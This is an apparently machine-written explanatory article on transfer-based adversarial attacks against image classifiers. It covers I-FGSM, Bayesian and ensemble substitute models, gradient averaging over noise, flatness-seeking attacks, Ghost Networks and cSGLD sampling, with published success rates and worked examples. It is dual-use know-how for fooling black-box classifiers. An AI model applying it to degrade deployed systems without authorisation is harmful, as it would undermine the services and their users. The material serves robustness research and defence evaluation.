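# Random Down-Sampling and Bayesian Substitute Models for Transferable Adversarial Attacks

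## Transfer attacks and why they often fail

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, usually very slightly, so that a machine learning system gives a wrong answer. For example, a neural network may label a photograph correctly but mislabel it after the attacker adds a faint pattern that a person can barely see. Random noise does far less harm, even when it is much stronger than the pattern.

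*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example for a natural input x as an input x′ that the classifier gets wrong and that satisfies D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where D is a distance and ε is a small number. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong label. The attack results below are all untargeted.

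How an attacker finds such an input depends on what they know. With white-box access, they have the network's architecture and weights, so they can compute how its output responds to every pixel. With black-box access, they have neither. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, divide black-box attacks by whether the attacker can still observe the network's numerical scores, only its final label, or nothing at all. An attacker who observes nothing has to create the input using a different network and hope it also fools the target, which is called a transfer attack. The attacker's own network is the substitute model, the target is the victim model, and transferability is how often examples made on the substitute also fool the victim.

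Early attacks trained a substitute model to imitate the target. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) sent 800 queries to classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, trained a substitute on the answers, and then fooled Amazon's classifier 96.19% of the time and Google's 88.94%. Much of the later work skips the queries and starts from a public network already trained for the same task.

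### Budget and success rate

The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make to any input coordinate (an ℓ∞ constraint). An ordinary image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower every value by up to 8 levels, about 3% of the range. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, stopped at 16 levels because people see changes of that size as slight noise, if they see them at all. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) describes a single ResNet-50 substitute (a 50-layer image network) with a budget of 16/255 as still the common protocol. Other papers use 8/255 or 4/255, and a success rate at one budget is a poor guide to the rate at another.

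The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that the victim mislabels:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left[f(x_i^{adv}) \neq y_i\right]$$

Here f is the victim, y_i is the true label, and the bracket is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The formula doesn't specify which N inputs to use. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reports two rates for one attack between two networks. The rate was 46% on only the examples that had already fooled the substitute, and 51% on all 1,000 attacked images, some of which the victim would have mislabelled anyway. It is cleaner to test only on images that the victims classify correctly before the attack.

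### FGSM and I-FGSM

Training a classifier means adjusting its weights to lower a loss, typically the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. A gradient attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the input to raise that loss. The gradient with respect to the input gives, for each input coordinate, the rate at which the loss changes as that coordinate increases.

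The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, uses only the signs of these numbers:

$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x, y)\right)$$

If the loss were linear in the input, this would be the best possible move within the budget, because each coordinate increases the loss most by moving the full distance ε in its own uphill direction. Real networks are only roughly linear over that distance. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes the method as designed to be fast, not optimal.

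The iterative version, I-FGSM, takes many small steps of size α and recomputes the gradient before each one:

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\left\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x_t, y)\right)\right\}, \quad x_0 = x$$

The clipping operation pulls any coordinate that has strayed more than ε from its original value back to the limit, and keeps everything between 0 and 255. Take four colour values with invented gradients, a budget of 8 levels and a step of 1 level:

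| Coordinate | Original value | Gradient | Allowed range | After FGSM | After one I-FGSM step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | +0.0200 | 112 to 128 | 128 | 121 |
| B | 64 | −0.0050 | 56 to 72 | 56 | 63 |
| C | 200 | +0.0001 | 192 to 208 | 208 | 201 |
| D | 3 | −0.0300 | 0 to 11 | 0 | 2 |

C moves as far as A, although its gradient is 200 times smaller, because the step uses only the gradient's sign. FGSM would move D to −5, but clipping stops it at 0. I-FGSM then computes a new gradient at (121, 63, 201, 2). If C's gradient is negative there, C goes back to 200. If A's gradient stays positive, A reaches 128 after eight steps and clipping keeps it there.

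Tiny changes suffice because their effects add up across many pixel values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose changing one value by one level changes the loss by 0.00001 on average. Moving every value 8 levels in the direction that increases the loss would then raise it by about 12, which cuts the probability of the correct label by a factor of more than 100,000. Goodfellow and colleagues gave essentially this argument for linear models, and proposed that neural networks behave linearly enough to have the same weakness.

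### One network fooled, ten mostly not

I-FGSM almost always fools the network that supplies its gradients. In *Making Substitute Models More Bayesian Can Enhance Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) ran it on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They used a perturbation budget of 8/255, 50 steps of 1/255, and 5,000 test images that the victim networks classified correctly. The attack fooled the ResNet-50 on 100% of the images. The same adversarial images fooled the victims, ten other ImageNet networks, 27.69% of the time on average, from 12.80% for PNASNet to 39.22% for VGG-19. Even for ResNet-152, a deeper network from the same family as ResNet-50, the rate was only 29.18%.

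Wang and colleagues also use a ResNet-50 substitute and report an I-FGSM average of 27.7%, but the match is a coincidence. Their budget is 16/255, and their average covers thirteen models, including the substitute itself at 99.6%. Without the substitute, the average drops to about 21.7%. Several of the other twelve are defended models or vision transformers, whose design differs a good deal from a ResNet's. One of the transformers, ViT, mislabelled just 7.5% of the images.

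### Why testers bother with transfer attacks

Someone testing their own classifier usually has white-box access, which allows stronger attacks than transfer. According to Carlini and colleagues, robustness to white-box attacks implies robustness to black-box attacks, but not the reverse. A transfer attack may therefore look like a poor test.

One reason to run a transfer attack is realism, since the people who attack a deployed spam filter may never see its weights. Another is that white-box tests can fail without anyone noticing. Some defences leave a network with gradients that are useless to an attacker, because they are close to zero or noisy, although damaging inputs still exist nearby. Researchers call this gradient masking, and *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) warns that it can make a weak model look robust. A transfer attack takes its gradients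 from another network, so masking in the victim does not weaken it in the same way. If the transferred examples do more damage than the white-box attack did, something is wrong with the white-box attack. *Stylized Adversarial Defense* (2020) includes this comparison among its sanity checks, and its defence passed, with higher accuracy under transferred attacks than under white-box ones.

This kind of check depends on the strength of the transfer attack. An attack that reaches 28% on undefended networks will seldom overtake a white-box attack, even if the victim masks its gradients. The choice of substitute can also weaken the check. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) compares attackers who may use a defended substitute with attackers who may not. Attackers with that option caused 3.73 times as much expected accuracy loss on CIFAR-10,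 a set of small images, and 2.15 times as much on ImageNet. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) finds something similar for adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples as well as ordinary ones. Networks trained this way resist examples from standard substitutes but are surprisingly fragile to examples from one another.

### The usual diagnosis

Goodfellow and colleagues explain transfer by arguing that networks trained on the same task learn similar functions, so a direction that raises the loss of one tends to raise the loss of another. On handwritten digits, with a perturbation budget of a quarter of the pixel range, examples aimed at one network in a group of twelve gave the whole group an error rate of 87.9%. That budget is very large and the dataset is very easy. On ImageNet at 8/255, the shared direction causes much less error.

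Transfer attacks are usually thought to fail because the perturbation fits peculiarities of the one network it came from. Kurakin and colleagues suggested this explanation in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* without studying it further, but their experiment is good evidence for it. They trained two copies of Inception v3 on the same data, with different random starting weights and a different order of training examples. Iterative adversarial examples that fooled one copy fooled the other only 41% to 46% of the time. Because the architecture and data were identical, the failures must come from differences in the weights that each training run reached. One-step FGSM examples transferred more often, at 56% to 58%, although they fooled their own source network less often.

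Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, found the same pattern across architectures at a budget of 16/255. On an Inception v3 substitute, FGSM fooled the substitute 72.3% of the time and Inception v4 28.2%. I-FGSM with ten steps fooled the substitute every time and Inception v4 only 22.8%. As they raised the number of steps from one to ten, success on the victims gradually fell. They describe I-FGSM as overfitting: it climbs into small regions of high loss that exist for this network and not for its neighbours. (Li and colleagues' baseline of 50 steps may therefore do somewhat worse on victims than a shorter run would have. Dong and colleagues stopped at ten, so their curve cannot settle by how much.)

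They also propose an analogy that most of the later remedies rely on. Making an adversarial example resembles training a model, with the image in the role of the weights, the substitute in the role of the training data, and the victims in the role of the test data. Attacking one substitute is then like training on a single data point, which suggests attacking more substitutes. Their results fit this. I-FGSM examples from a single substitute fooled Inception v3 between 26.7% and 37.8% of the time, depending on the substitute. When they attacked three substitutes at once, by averaging the networks' raw outputs, the examples fooled it 72.1% of the time.

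Perturbation size may explain part of the pattern. FGSM moves nearly every pixel by the full budget, whereas ten small steps with changing signs leave many pixels short of it, so the FGSM perturbation is larger overall. Dong and colleagues' momentum method carries over a running sum of past gradients, which steadies the steps. It transfers far better than I-FGSM, and they note that part of the benefit may come from larger perturbations. The frequent disagreement between two copies of one network is stronger evidence for the diagnosis, because perturbation size does not explain it.

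### Averaging over networks

Training three or more large networks takes a lot of computation, and the Bayesian approach provides many networks with less. Explaining it requires a few terms from probability.

An expectation is the average of a random quantity, with each possible value weighted by its probability. For one throw of a fair die, it is 3.5. When there are too many possibilities to add up, one can average random samples instead, which gives a Monte Carlo estimate. For the die, this could mean averaging a hundred throws.

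Ordinary training produces one setting of the weights, although many others would fit the training data about as well, as the two copies of Inception v3 show. A posterior is a probability distribution over all the settings, in which each setting's probability depends on how well it explains the training data and how plausible it was beforehand. Bayesian model averaging predicts by taking the expectation over this distribution. Suppose only three settings were possible, with posterior probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and they gave the label "cat" probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. The averaged prediction would be 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.04 = 0.67. A ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights, so the exact average can't be computed in practice. Instead, one draws M settings from an approximate posterior and averages their predictions. An attacker can draw M settings the same way and look for a perturbation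 that raises the average loss of the M networks instead of the loss of one.

Li and colleagues justify this by assuming that all networks trained for a task, including the victims, follow a common distribution, but they concede that nobody can realistically estimate it. A posterior over the weights of a ResNet-50 contains other ResNet-50s but no VGG-19, so it covers differences like those between the two Inception copies more directly than differences in architecture. Experiments have to determine whether it also helps with differences in architecture.

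An attacker can randomize the substitute model's weights or its input. To randomize the weights, the attacker draws new ones at each step from a posterior, which may come from special fine-tuning of the substitute, as in Li and colleagues' method. To randomize the input, which can be done with fixed weights, the attacker adds random noise to an image or keeps a random subset of the points in a point cloud, a set of 3D points that represents an object's surface. Both approaches replace the single gradient in the I-FGSM formula with an average of several, each of which requires a separate forward and backward pass through a substitute.

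## What averaging gradients over random samples does

I-FGSM raises the loss of one network at one input. An attack that uses random draws raises an average loss instead. Let w be the substitute's weights, drawn from a distribution, and let τ be a random change to the input, such as added noise or the removal of some points. The attacker looks for the perturbation δ, within the budget, that gives the largest expected loss:

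$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{w,\tau}\left[L(\tau(x+\delta),\, y,\, w)\right]$$

If the weights are fixed, only the input is random. If τ doesn't change the input, the method is an attack on a Bayesian substitute model.

Each attack step needs the gradient of this expectation. The distributions of w and τ don't depend on δ, so the gradient of the average equals the average of the gradients, and a mean over samples estimates it. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Bayesian Attacks*, combine M sampled networks with S samples of input noise e, which gives the Monte Carlo gradient

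$$\hat{g}_t = \frac{1}{MS}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_{k=1}^{S}\nabla_x L(x_t + e_k,\, y,\, w_j)$$

The attack then takes an ordinary I-FGSM step along the sign of this average. It can sample new networks at every step, so an attack with 50 steps and five networks per step uses 250 different networks.

The estimate is correct on average, and its expected squared error is inversely proportional to the number of independent samples, so four times as many samples halve the typical error. The M × S grid is slightly less accurate than M × S independent samples would be, because the formula reuses the same noise samples for every network. With M = S = 5, it averages 25 gradients, but the error from the choice of weights shrinks only as much as it would with five samples.

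This error matters because the attack keeps only the sign of each gradient value. Suppose the true average gradient for one pixel value is +0.01, and individual samples are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 0.05. One sample gives the correct sign about 58% of the time, so the attack moves the pixel in the wrong direction on about 42% of its steps. Averaging five samples gives the correct sign 67% of the time, and averaging 25 gives it 84% of the time.

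### Gaussian noise smooths the loss

If the random change is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the expected loss is a blurred copy of the original loss, in which each point takes the average value of its surroundings:

$$L_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{e\sim N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\left[L(x+e)\right], \qquad \nabla L_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_e\left[\nabla L(x+e)\right]$$

The average of many noisy gradients is the exact gradient of a smoother function. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018) used this identity to build an attack in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*. *The Ultimate Combo* (2023) adds a theorem that the gradients become smoother as σ grows.

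A Taylor expansion shows what the blurring does when the noise is small. To second order,

$$L(x+e) \approx L(x) + e^{\top}\nabla L(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, e^{\top} H(x)\, e$$

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves. The noise averages to zero, so the middle term disappears. Different coordinates of the noise are independent and each has variance σ², so only the diagonal of H survives in the last term:

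$$L_\sigma(x) \approx L(x) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\,H(x)$$

The trace, tr H, is the sum of the curvatures along all coordinates. It is negative at a peak, and more negative the narrower the peak. Blurring therefore lowers narrow peaks more than broad ones, so an attack on the blurred loss tends to end up on a broad peak. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Negative Hessian Trace Regularization* (2025) regularizes the trace directly.

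The second-order approximation is accurate only when the noise is small, as a one-dimensional loss shows. Take L(x) = x + 0.2 sin(20x), a steady upward slope with a ripple on it. Its gradient is 1 + 4 cos(20x), which is negative at about 42% of positions, so an attacker who follows it often moves down the overall slope. Averaging over noise with σ = 0.1 multiplies the ripple by exp(−20²σ²/2), or about 0.14. The averaged gradient then stays between 0.46 and 1.54, so it always points up the slope. For the same σ, the second-order formula gives a factor of −1, which would invert the ripple. At σ = 0.02, the formula gives 0.920 and the exact factor is 0.923.

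Too much noise also blurs the features that the attacker wants to follow. Wu and colleagues found that attack success peaked at an intermediate noise level σ of about 15 colour levels for a ResNet-18 substitute and 20 for DenseNet-161.

### Sampling noise and shared error

A toy example separates the errors that averaging removes from those it leaves in place. Suppose there is a direction of length 1 that raises the loss of every network trained for the task. Each sampled gradient consists of this shared direction plus independent random noise with an expected squared length of 4. Averaging M samples leaves the shared direction alone and cuts the noise's expected squared length to 4/M. In a space with many thousands of dimensions, random noise is almost perpendicular to any fixed direction, so the cosine between the average and the shared direction is about

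$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+4/M}}$$

A cosine of 1 means two directions coincide, and 0 means they are perpendicular. The formula gives a cosine of 0.45 for one sample, 0.75 for five and 0.93 for 25.

The substitute may also have an error that is the same in every sample. If this error has a squared length of 1 and is perpendicular to the shared direction, averaging does not reduce it, and the cosine becomes 1/√(2 + 4/M). The values drop to 0.41, 0.60 and 0.68, and the cosine approaches only 0.71 as M grows.

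That ceiling rises only if more of the substitute's error varies from sample to sample. Suppose the attacker draws from more varied networks, so that half of the common error becomes noise that differs between samples. The remaining common error has a squared length of 0.5, and the noise has a squared length of 4.5. The third column of results below shows this case. The last column shows a sampler that removes just as much common error but whose noise has a squared length of 20, as might happen if the weight changes were large enough to damage the networks.

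| Samples M | Noise 4, no common error | Noise 4, common error 1 | Noise 4.5, common error 0.5 | Noise 20, common error 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| 25 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

The very noisy sampler would do better than the plain one with enough samples, but at 25 samples it still does worse. Variety among the samples therefore helps only if it reduces the error they share and the attacker can use enough samples to average out the extra noise. If the success rate stops rising as M grows, the remaining error may be common to all the samples, in which case more of the same samples won't help.

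### Average loss and average probability

An attack derived from Bayesian model averaging would make the average probability of the correct label as small as possible. Li and colleagues start there, but their third equation replaces this with making the average loss as large as possible, as if the two were the same. Their follow-up paper takes the same step. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability, and Jensen's inequality shows that the two objectives differ:

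$$-\log\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_i p_i\right) \le \frac{1}{M}\sum_i -\log p_i$$

Here pᵢ is the probability that network i gives to the correct label. The two sides are equal only when all the networks agree. Since the average loss is the larger side, a high average loss doesn't guarantee a low average probability. With two networks and two candidate perturbations, the objectives can prefer different ones:

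| Perturbation | p₁ | p₂ | Average probability | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| B | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 2.31 |

An attacker who minimizes the average probability chooses A, which leaves both networks uncertain, while one who maximizes the average loss chooses B, which fools one network completely but leaves the other with 99% confidence in the right answer. A seems the better choice against an unknown victim.

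The gradients differ in the same way. For the usual loss, a network's influence on the gradient of the average loss, measured at its raw score for the correct label, is proportional to 1 − p. At B, this is 0.99 for the network that is already fooled and 0.01 for the one that isn't, so the attack keeps working mainly on the first network. For the average probability, the influence is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.0099 for both networks.

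How much this matters depends on how far the networks disagree. If they give the correct label probabilities of 0.55 and 0.65, the two sides of Jensen's inequality differ by only about 0.003, against 1.61 for B. Small random changes to one network's weights may well keep an attack in the first situation, at least early on. Li and colleagues run their attack on the average loss, so their success rates are evidence for that version, and the Bayesian formula describes a slightly different attack. (Dong and colleagues' ensemble averaged raw outputs before computing the loss, which is different again.)

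### Evidence that averaging removes noise

Averaging may help transfer by removing noise from the gradient, leading the attack to flatter regions of the loss, or bringing in a more diverse set of models. These three main explanations overlap. By the expansion above, averaging over Gaussian input noise both steadies the gradient and favours flat peaks, so we can't distinguish the first two explanations from such an attack's success alone.

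Wu and colleagues argue for the noise explanation, proposing that even an accurate network's gradient is full of local fluctuations and that these don't transfer. To test this, they measured the cosine between the substitute's averaged gradient and the victim's gradient on 5,000 ImageNet images, for one pair of similar networks and one pair of different ones. The cosine was higher than for the unaveraged gradient and rose steadily with the number of samples, as it does in the toy example.

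They also split a ResNet-34 gradient into its average over 1,000 noisy samples and the perpendicular remainder. A small step along either part fooled the ResNet-34. On a DenseNet-121, a small step along the average changed the label, while even a large step along the remainder did not. The remainder seems to be noise that fools only the ResNet-34, although this result comes from a single image.

The success rates suggest that averaging gradients helps beyond the extra computation it uses. With a DenseNet-121 substitute, a VGG-13 victim and a budget of 15 levels, I-FGSM succeeded 58.7% of the time with five steps and 62.2% with 100 steps. Five steps that each averaged 20 noisy gradients also took 100 gradient evaluations, but succeeded 82.2% of the time.

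### Flat peaks and "deceptive flatness"

The flatness account assumes that the victim's loss surface resembles the substitute's but doesn't match it exactly. If an adversarial example sits on a narrow spike of the substitute's loss, a small mismatch leaves it with a low loss on the victim. On a broad plateau, the loss stays high. Consistent with this, Wu and colleagues found that examples made by averaging gradients over Gaussian noise also survived rotation, blurring and JPEG compression better than ordinary ones.

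Several attacks seek flat peaks on purpose. One of them, PGN, penalizes large gradients near the adversarial example. The paper that introduced it, *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023), reports that flatness helped in experiments but that theoretical analysis is lacking. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024) also reports a lack of theoretical analysis.

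Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, distinguish two measures of flatness around an adversarial example x′, within a radius ξ:

$$\Psi_0 = \max_{z}\left[L(x') - L(z)\right], \qquad \Psi_1 = \xi \cdot \max_{z}\left\|\nabla L(z)\right\|_2$$

where z ranges over the points within that radius. Ψ₀, the zeroth-order measure, is the largest drop in loss nearby. Ψ₁, the first-order measure, depends on the steepest gradient nearby. Zhang and colleagues argue that attacks based on Ψ₀ get stuck if the radius is too small, and that attacks based on Ψ₁, such as PGN, can settle in an area that looks flat but has sharp changes close by. They call this deceptive flatness, and their remedy is to penalize a weighted sum of the two measures.

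By these definitions, a low Ψ₁ rules out a steep gradient anywhere within the radius. Deceptive flatness must therefore come from sharp spots just outside the radius, or from attacks that sample only a few points inside it.

The paper's ablation, a test that adds the method's parts one at a time, starts from a momentum attack that averages 20 random samples per step. Adding the flatness part raised success on six victim models by 5.4 to 15.0 points across two substitutes. However, the attack then computes four gradients per sample instead of one, so each step takes 80 gradient evaluations instead of 20.

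The flatness penalty may also contribute little. Zhang and colleagues found that their combined gradient could change sign after about seven steps, so they added the three extra gradients to it directly. With the settings they list, the penalty's coefficient is about 0.003 and the four gradients have weights between 0.998 and 1.002, so the result is close to a plain average over four neighbouring points. Most of the extra points lie slightly downhill, so the average may still favour broad peaks, but the ablation can't separate that effect from the benefit of using four times as many gradients.

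They also derive an upper bound on how badly an example does on the victim. The bound depends on the example's loss on the substitute, its flatness, and the largest gap between the two networks' losses nearby. Flatness does not reduce this gap, which corresponds to the common error in the toy example. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) reaches a similar bound and addresses both flatness and the gap by seeking flat regions across a diverse set of substitutes. *Transferability Bound Theory* also derives a bound, but uses it to challenge the belief that flatter examples transfer better. The theory is therefore unsettled, and the case for flatness rests mainly on experiments.

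### Gradient-guided sampling

Niu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling*, argue that averaging purely random samples flattens the loss around the example but also lowers its peak. They keep the random size of each noise value but take its sign from the gradient of the previous sample, which moves each new sample toward higher loss. They also tried taking the sign from the sum of all earlier gradients in the same step.

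All the attacks below use a ResNet-50 substitute, a perturbation budget of 16/255, ten steps and momentum. The success rates are averages over eight other networks. The averages for momentum alone and PGN are calculated from the paper's results for each network.

| Sampling within each step | Samples per step | Average success on eight victims |
|---|---|---|
| None (momentum only) | 1 | 28.6% |
| Guided by the sum of earlier gradients | 20 | 58.8% |
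| Random | 20 | 63.7% |
| PGN | 20 | 73.8% |
| Guided by the previous gradient | 20 | 79.9% |

Plain random averaging accounts for 35 of the 51 points between the first row and the last. PGN scores 10 points higher than random sampling, although Niu and colleagues find that its peaks are flatter and lower. This suggests that flatness matters more than height, but PGN also used more computation, running at about half the speed of the guided method.

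The guided method uses as many samples as random sampling, so extra computation can't explain its 16-point advantage. Noise removal can't fully explain it either. The guided samples depend on one another and are biased toward higher loss, so their average doesn't estimate the gradient of the blurred loss. Niu and colleagues attribute the advantage to reaching a loss peak that is both flat and high, and their loss plots are consistent with this.

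Guiding the sampling by the sum of earlier gradients did worse than random sampling. The later gradients became very similar to the average, so each new sample added little. Zhang and colleagues instead steered each sample away from recent ones and gained only 0.3 to 2.9 points. Both results fit the toy example. Near-duplicate samples waste computation, but spreading samples around one image on one network does not remove that network's error.

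The advantage of guided sampling also depends on the substitute. Over ten runs with an Inception v3 substitute, it averaged 69.6%, against 70.4% for NCS, a rival sampling method. With ResNet-50, it scored almost nine points higher than NCS.

### Evidence for diverse models

Li and colleagues attribute their gains to diversity among the sampled networks. They extend the argument to inputs in the follow-up paper, because different networks may preprocess an image differently and would accumulate different perturbations during an attack. Adding noise to the input imitates some of that variation, but every gradient still comes from the same weights unless the attacker randomizes those too.

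Niu and colleagues' results allow a cleaner check, because they ran the same attacks on one network and on three at once: a ResNet-50, an Inception v3 and a vision transformer. Averaging their figures over the six victims that were not among the three gives:

| Attack | ResNet-50 only | Three networks |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum only | 28.8% | 52.9% |
| Gradient-guided sampling | 81.6% | 94.2% |

The extra networks helped even after 20 samples per step had steadied the gradient, as the toy example predicts if part of the remaining error comes from the substitute. Three networks also need three times as many gradient evaluations, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation. These networks have different architectures and were trained separately, but networks drawn from a single training run will probably share more of their errors.

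## Drawing many substitutes from one network: dropout, cSGLD and LGV

Several methods produce multiple substitutes with less computation than training each one separately. Monte Carlo dropout and Ghost Networks randomly alter a trained network during the attack and need no further training. cSGLD saves many sets of weights during one specially scheduled training run. LGV starts from a trained network, trains it for a few more epochs (passes through the training data), and saves sets of weights along the way.

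### Dropout as a way to sample weights

Dropout sets each unit's output to zero with some probability during training, so that the network can't rely on any single unit. It is normally switched off at test time, but *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) leaves it on.

Each random pattern of dropped units is equivalent to a different set of weights. Suppose a layer multiplies its input h by a weight matrix W, and z is a vector with a 0 for every dropped unit and a 1 for every other unit. Then

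$$W\,(z \odot h) = \left(W\,\mathrm{diag}(z)\right)h$$

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Dropping unit j therefore has the same effect as setting column j of W to zero. For example, let W have rows (2, −1) and (0.5, 3), and let h = (1, 2). Dropping the second unit gives the output (2, 0.5), and so does replacing the second column of W with zeros. A layer with 100 inputs has 2¹⁰⁰ such patterns, or about 10³⁰.

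Monte Carlo dropout runs the network many times, each time with a new dropout pattern, and averages the outputs. Gal and Ghahramani prove that if dropout precedes every weight layer, training with dropout fits the distribution it induces over weights to the posterior of a related probabilistic model, the deep Gaussian process. Each pattern is then a draw from an approximate posterior, and an attacker can take a new draw at every gradient evaluation without extra computation.

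The proof doesn't cover most image classifiers, because they don't use dropout so widely. ResNet-50 has none, and Inception v3 has it only near the output. In preliminary experiments for *Learning Transferable Adversarial Examples via Ghost Networks*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2018) found that switching on a network's existing dropout layers did not help transfer. A dropout layer near the output changes only the last features, so all the draws share the earlier ones.

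### Ghost Networks

Their remedy is to add randomness throughout the finished network. In networks without skip connections, such as Inception v3, they insert dropout at every block, with a drop rate Λ. In a ResNet, each block adds its result F to a copy of its input, and this copy travels along a skip connection. They multiply the copy by a random number:

$$x_{l+1} = \lambda_l\, x_l + F(x_l, W_l), \qquad \lambda_l \sim U[1-\Lambda,\ 1+\Lambda]$$

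They raised Λ until the network's accuracy dropped by about 10%. This gave drop rates of 0.6% for Inception v3 and 1.2% for Inception v4, and a skip-connection Λ of 0.22 for ResNet-50, 0.16 for ResNet-101 and 0.12 for ResNet-152. Deeper networks need a smaller Λ because the multipliers compound. At these settings, the product of the multipliers has a standard deviation of about 0.54 for ResNet-50, which has 16 multipliers, and about 0.52 for ResNet-152, which has 50.

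The altered copies are called ghost networks, and the attack can use a different one at each step instead of averaging several. This takes no more computation than attacking one network, because the averaging happens across steps. In the earlier toy example, a single sample gave the correct sign for a pixel 58% of the time. Over 50 steps, the pixel would on average move in the right direction 29 times and in the wrong direction 21 times, a net gain of 8 steps. If each step is a tenth of the budget, the pixel covers 80% of the distance to its limit. The averaging works only if the errors change from step to step.

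The Ghost Networks experiments show that fresh draws matter. They use I-FGSM with a budget of 8 levels and ten steps, and average the success rate over the other networks in a group of nine, three of which were adversarially trained.

| Networks attacked | Gradients per step | Different networks used | ResNet-50 substitute | Inception v3 substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 1 | 1 | 16.3% | 5.3% |
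| One ghost network throughout | 1 | 1 | 8.4% | 1.7% |
| A new ghost network each step | 1 | 10 | 23.4% | 6.3% |
| The same ten ghost networks each step | 10 | 10 | 28.8% | 6.3% |
| Ten new ghost networks each step | 10 | 100 | 35.9% | 12.3% |

A single ghost network is a worse substitute than the original, and the benefit comes only from using many. The last two rows use the same amount of computation, so the gain between them must come from the larger number of different networks. But at one gradient per step, the gain for Inception v3 is only one point.

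Li, Bai and colleagues also compared ghost networks with separately trained ones, this time averaging over all nine networks, including the substitute. Three separately trained ResNet-50s reached 33.6%. Thirty ghost networks made from one ResNet-50 reached 38.3% with the same number of gradient evaluations, and thirty made from all three reached 41.1%. They conclude that the number of networks matters more than training them separately. However, the ghost networks changed during the attack while the three separate networks stayed fixed, which also favours the ghost networks.

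They also measured diversity and found that ghost networks disagreed with one another at least as much as separately trained networks did. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because damaging a network also makes it disagree with other networks. *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) offers another explanation for the gains, which is that both kinds of alteration weaken the interactions within a perturbation. These interactions are effects that appear only when several parts of the perturbation act together.

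### cSGLD: many networks from one training run

Ghost networks all keep the weights that one training run reached. An attacker can get different weights by saving them during training, but ordinary training settles on one solution, after which the weights hardly change. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Cyclical Stochastic Gradient MCMC for Bayesian Deep Learning*, use noise and a repeating learning-rate schedule to keep the weights changing.

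The noise comes from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which changes the training update to

$$w_k = w_{k-1} - \alpha_k \nabla U(w_{k-1}) + \sqrt{2\alpha_k}\ \epsilon_k$$

Here U is the negative logarithm of the posterior, estimated from a small batch of training data, α is the step size, and ε is standard Gaussian noise. The noise is scaled to keep the weights moving through the posterior instead of stopping at its peak. For a single weight whose posterior is a Gaussian with variance 1, the update becomes w ← (1 − α)w + √(2α) ε. The weight's variance then converges to 1/(1 − α/2), which is 1.005 for α = 0.01 and 1.33 for α = 0.5. Without the noise, the variance would shrink to zero.

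Small steps therefore sample accurately, but they rarely leave the neighbourhood of one solution. The cyclical version, cSGLD, divides training into cycles and lowers the step size within each:

$$\alpha(r) = \frac{\alpha_0}{2}\left[\cos(\pi r) + 1\right]$$

where r is the fraction of the cycle completed. The cycle begins with large steps and no added noise, which carry the weights to a new region. Near the end, when the steps are small, the method adds noise and saves sets of weights. The next cycle starts again at the full step size α₀. In a 45-epoch cycle, the step size has fallen to about 1% of α₀ when the last three epochs begin.

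Gubri, Cordy and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient and Transferable Adversarial Examples from Bayesian Neural Networks*, turned this into an attack. They assume that the attacker knows the victim's architecture and training data but not its weights. The outcome of training is partly random, as the two copies of Inception v3 showed, so to the attacker the victim's weights are a random draw. They argue that this draw comes approximately from the posterior, citing evidence that ordinary training behaves roughly like a Bayesian sampler, though they acknowledge that this hasn't been proved.

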